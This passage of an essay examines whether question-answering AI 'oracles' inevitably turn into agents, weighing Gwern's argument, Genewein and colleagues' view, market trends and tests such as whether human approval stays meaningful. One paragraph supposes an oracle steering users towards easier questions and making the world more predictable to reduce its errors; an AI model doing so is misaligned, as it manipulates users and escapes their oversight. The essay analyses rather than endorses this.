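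The economic argument is the stronger of the two. Choosing a useful experiment, or deciding how long to think about a question, is a kind of action, but it doesn't require lasting goals in the outside world. An answer-only system could propose the ten tests and let the engineer carry them out, which would lose some speed but very little knowledge. Today's agents also gained much of their ability by learning to predict text, before anyone trained them to act. Gwern may be right that some agency is nearly always useful for learning, but that doesn't mean the most intelligent system must pursue its own projects.

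The market has gone roughly as Gwern expected. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, it could only reply to messages. By 2026 the leading companies were selling systems that browse websites, write and run programs, and work for hours on a single instruction. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says agents make business sense because users want them. Many people still use the same products mainly to ask questions, but it has become rare for a company to offer a leading general model only for answering them.

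It has also become harder to tell an oracle from an agent. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) describes systems that return only an answer but may use tools, pursue goals and change things elsewhere while producing it. Someone who asks for the cheapest way to get to Lisbon may receive one line of text, after the system has searched twenty websites and opened an account on one of them. To the user, this looks like an oracle. A government that required AI systems to do nothing except answer questions would have to examine what they did before they answered.

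Genewein and colleagues think there was never a sharp distinction between an oracle and an agent. In their view, a question-answering machine that interacts with a world that persists between questions is already an agent, and its only actions are pieces of text. If its goal is to make few errors in future, it has a reason to make the world more predictable and to lead its users towards easier questions, such as whether the sun will rise tomorrow.

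They are right that answers are actions, as the case of the bank's depositors shows. But a thermometer's readings also affect what people do, and they aren't dangerous, because the thermometer doesn't choose them for that effect. The danger comes from a machine that selects its answers for their effects, and whether it does so depends on its training. A system that starts afresh with each question, and whose makers never reward it for what happens afterwards, has no incentive to influence which questions come next. Commercial systems are rarely built this way. Their makers give them memories of past conversations and improve them according to what users like, so a company could bring back the incentive without deciding to build an agent.

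Users may also turn a tool back into an agent. *Tools want to become agents*, a short online post, describes someone who asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources available. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be cleverer and faster than any employee, so the best plan could well be to put the tool in charge of carrying it out. This advice might be honest, and it would look better the more capable the tool was.

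### What would count against the drift

Gwern's essay allows that laws, unusual situations and the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents or stop it, but maintains that the pressure will always be there. A prediction of permanent pressure is hard to refute, since anyone can explain a lasting tool by saying that its time hasn't come. Some observations would nevertheless count against it:

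- Customers keep choosing answer-only systems for years in a field where the law allows agents and the agents are reliable. Caution about agents that still make silly mistakes wouldn't count.
- A system that its makers trained only to predict matches the best agents at science or forecasting, for the same cost in computing. This would undermine Gwern's second argument even if agents still sold better.
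- People who approve a machine's proposals continue to reject some of them, and turn out to be right when they do. If they reject one in 10,000, the approval is probably a formality.
- Companies or countries that require human approval keep up with rivals that don't, or the rivals adopt the same rule.

There is some precedent for limiting what machines do on their own. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, became one of the most useful AI systems in biology though it only predicts. Airlines still carry two pilots on planes that mostly fly themselves, because regulators require every airline to. AlphaFold answers only one kind of question, though, and agents can use it as a tool. The pilots are a better precedent, since they show that a whole industry can keep people in charge for decades at considerable expense. But the danger of a crash is obvious to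 passengers, and an airline gains only a little by leaving out a pilot. A company that let its oracle act might gain much more, and its customers might not notice the change.
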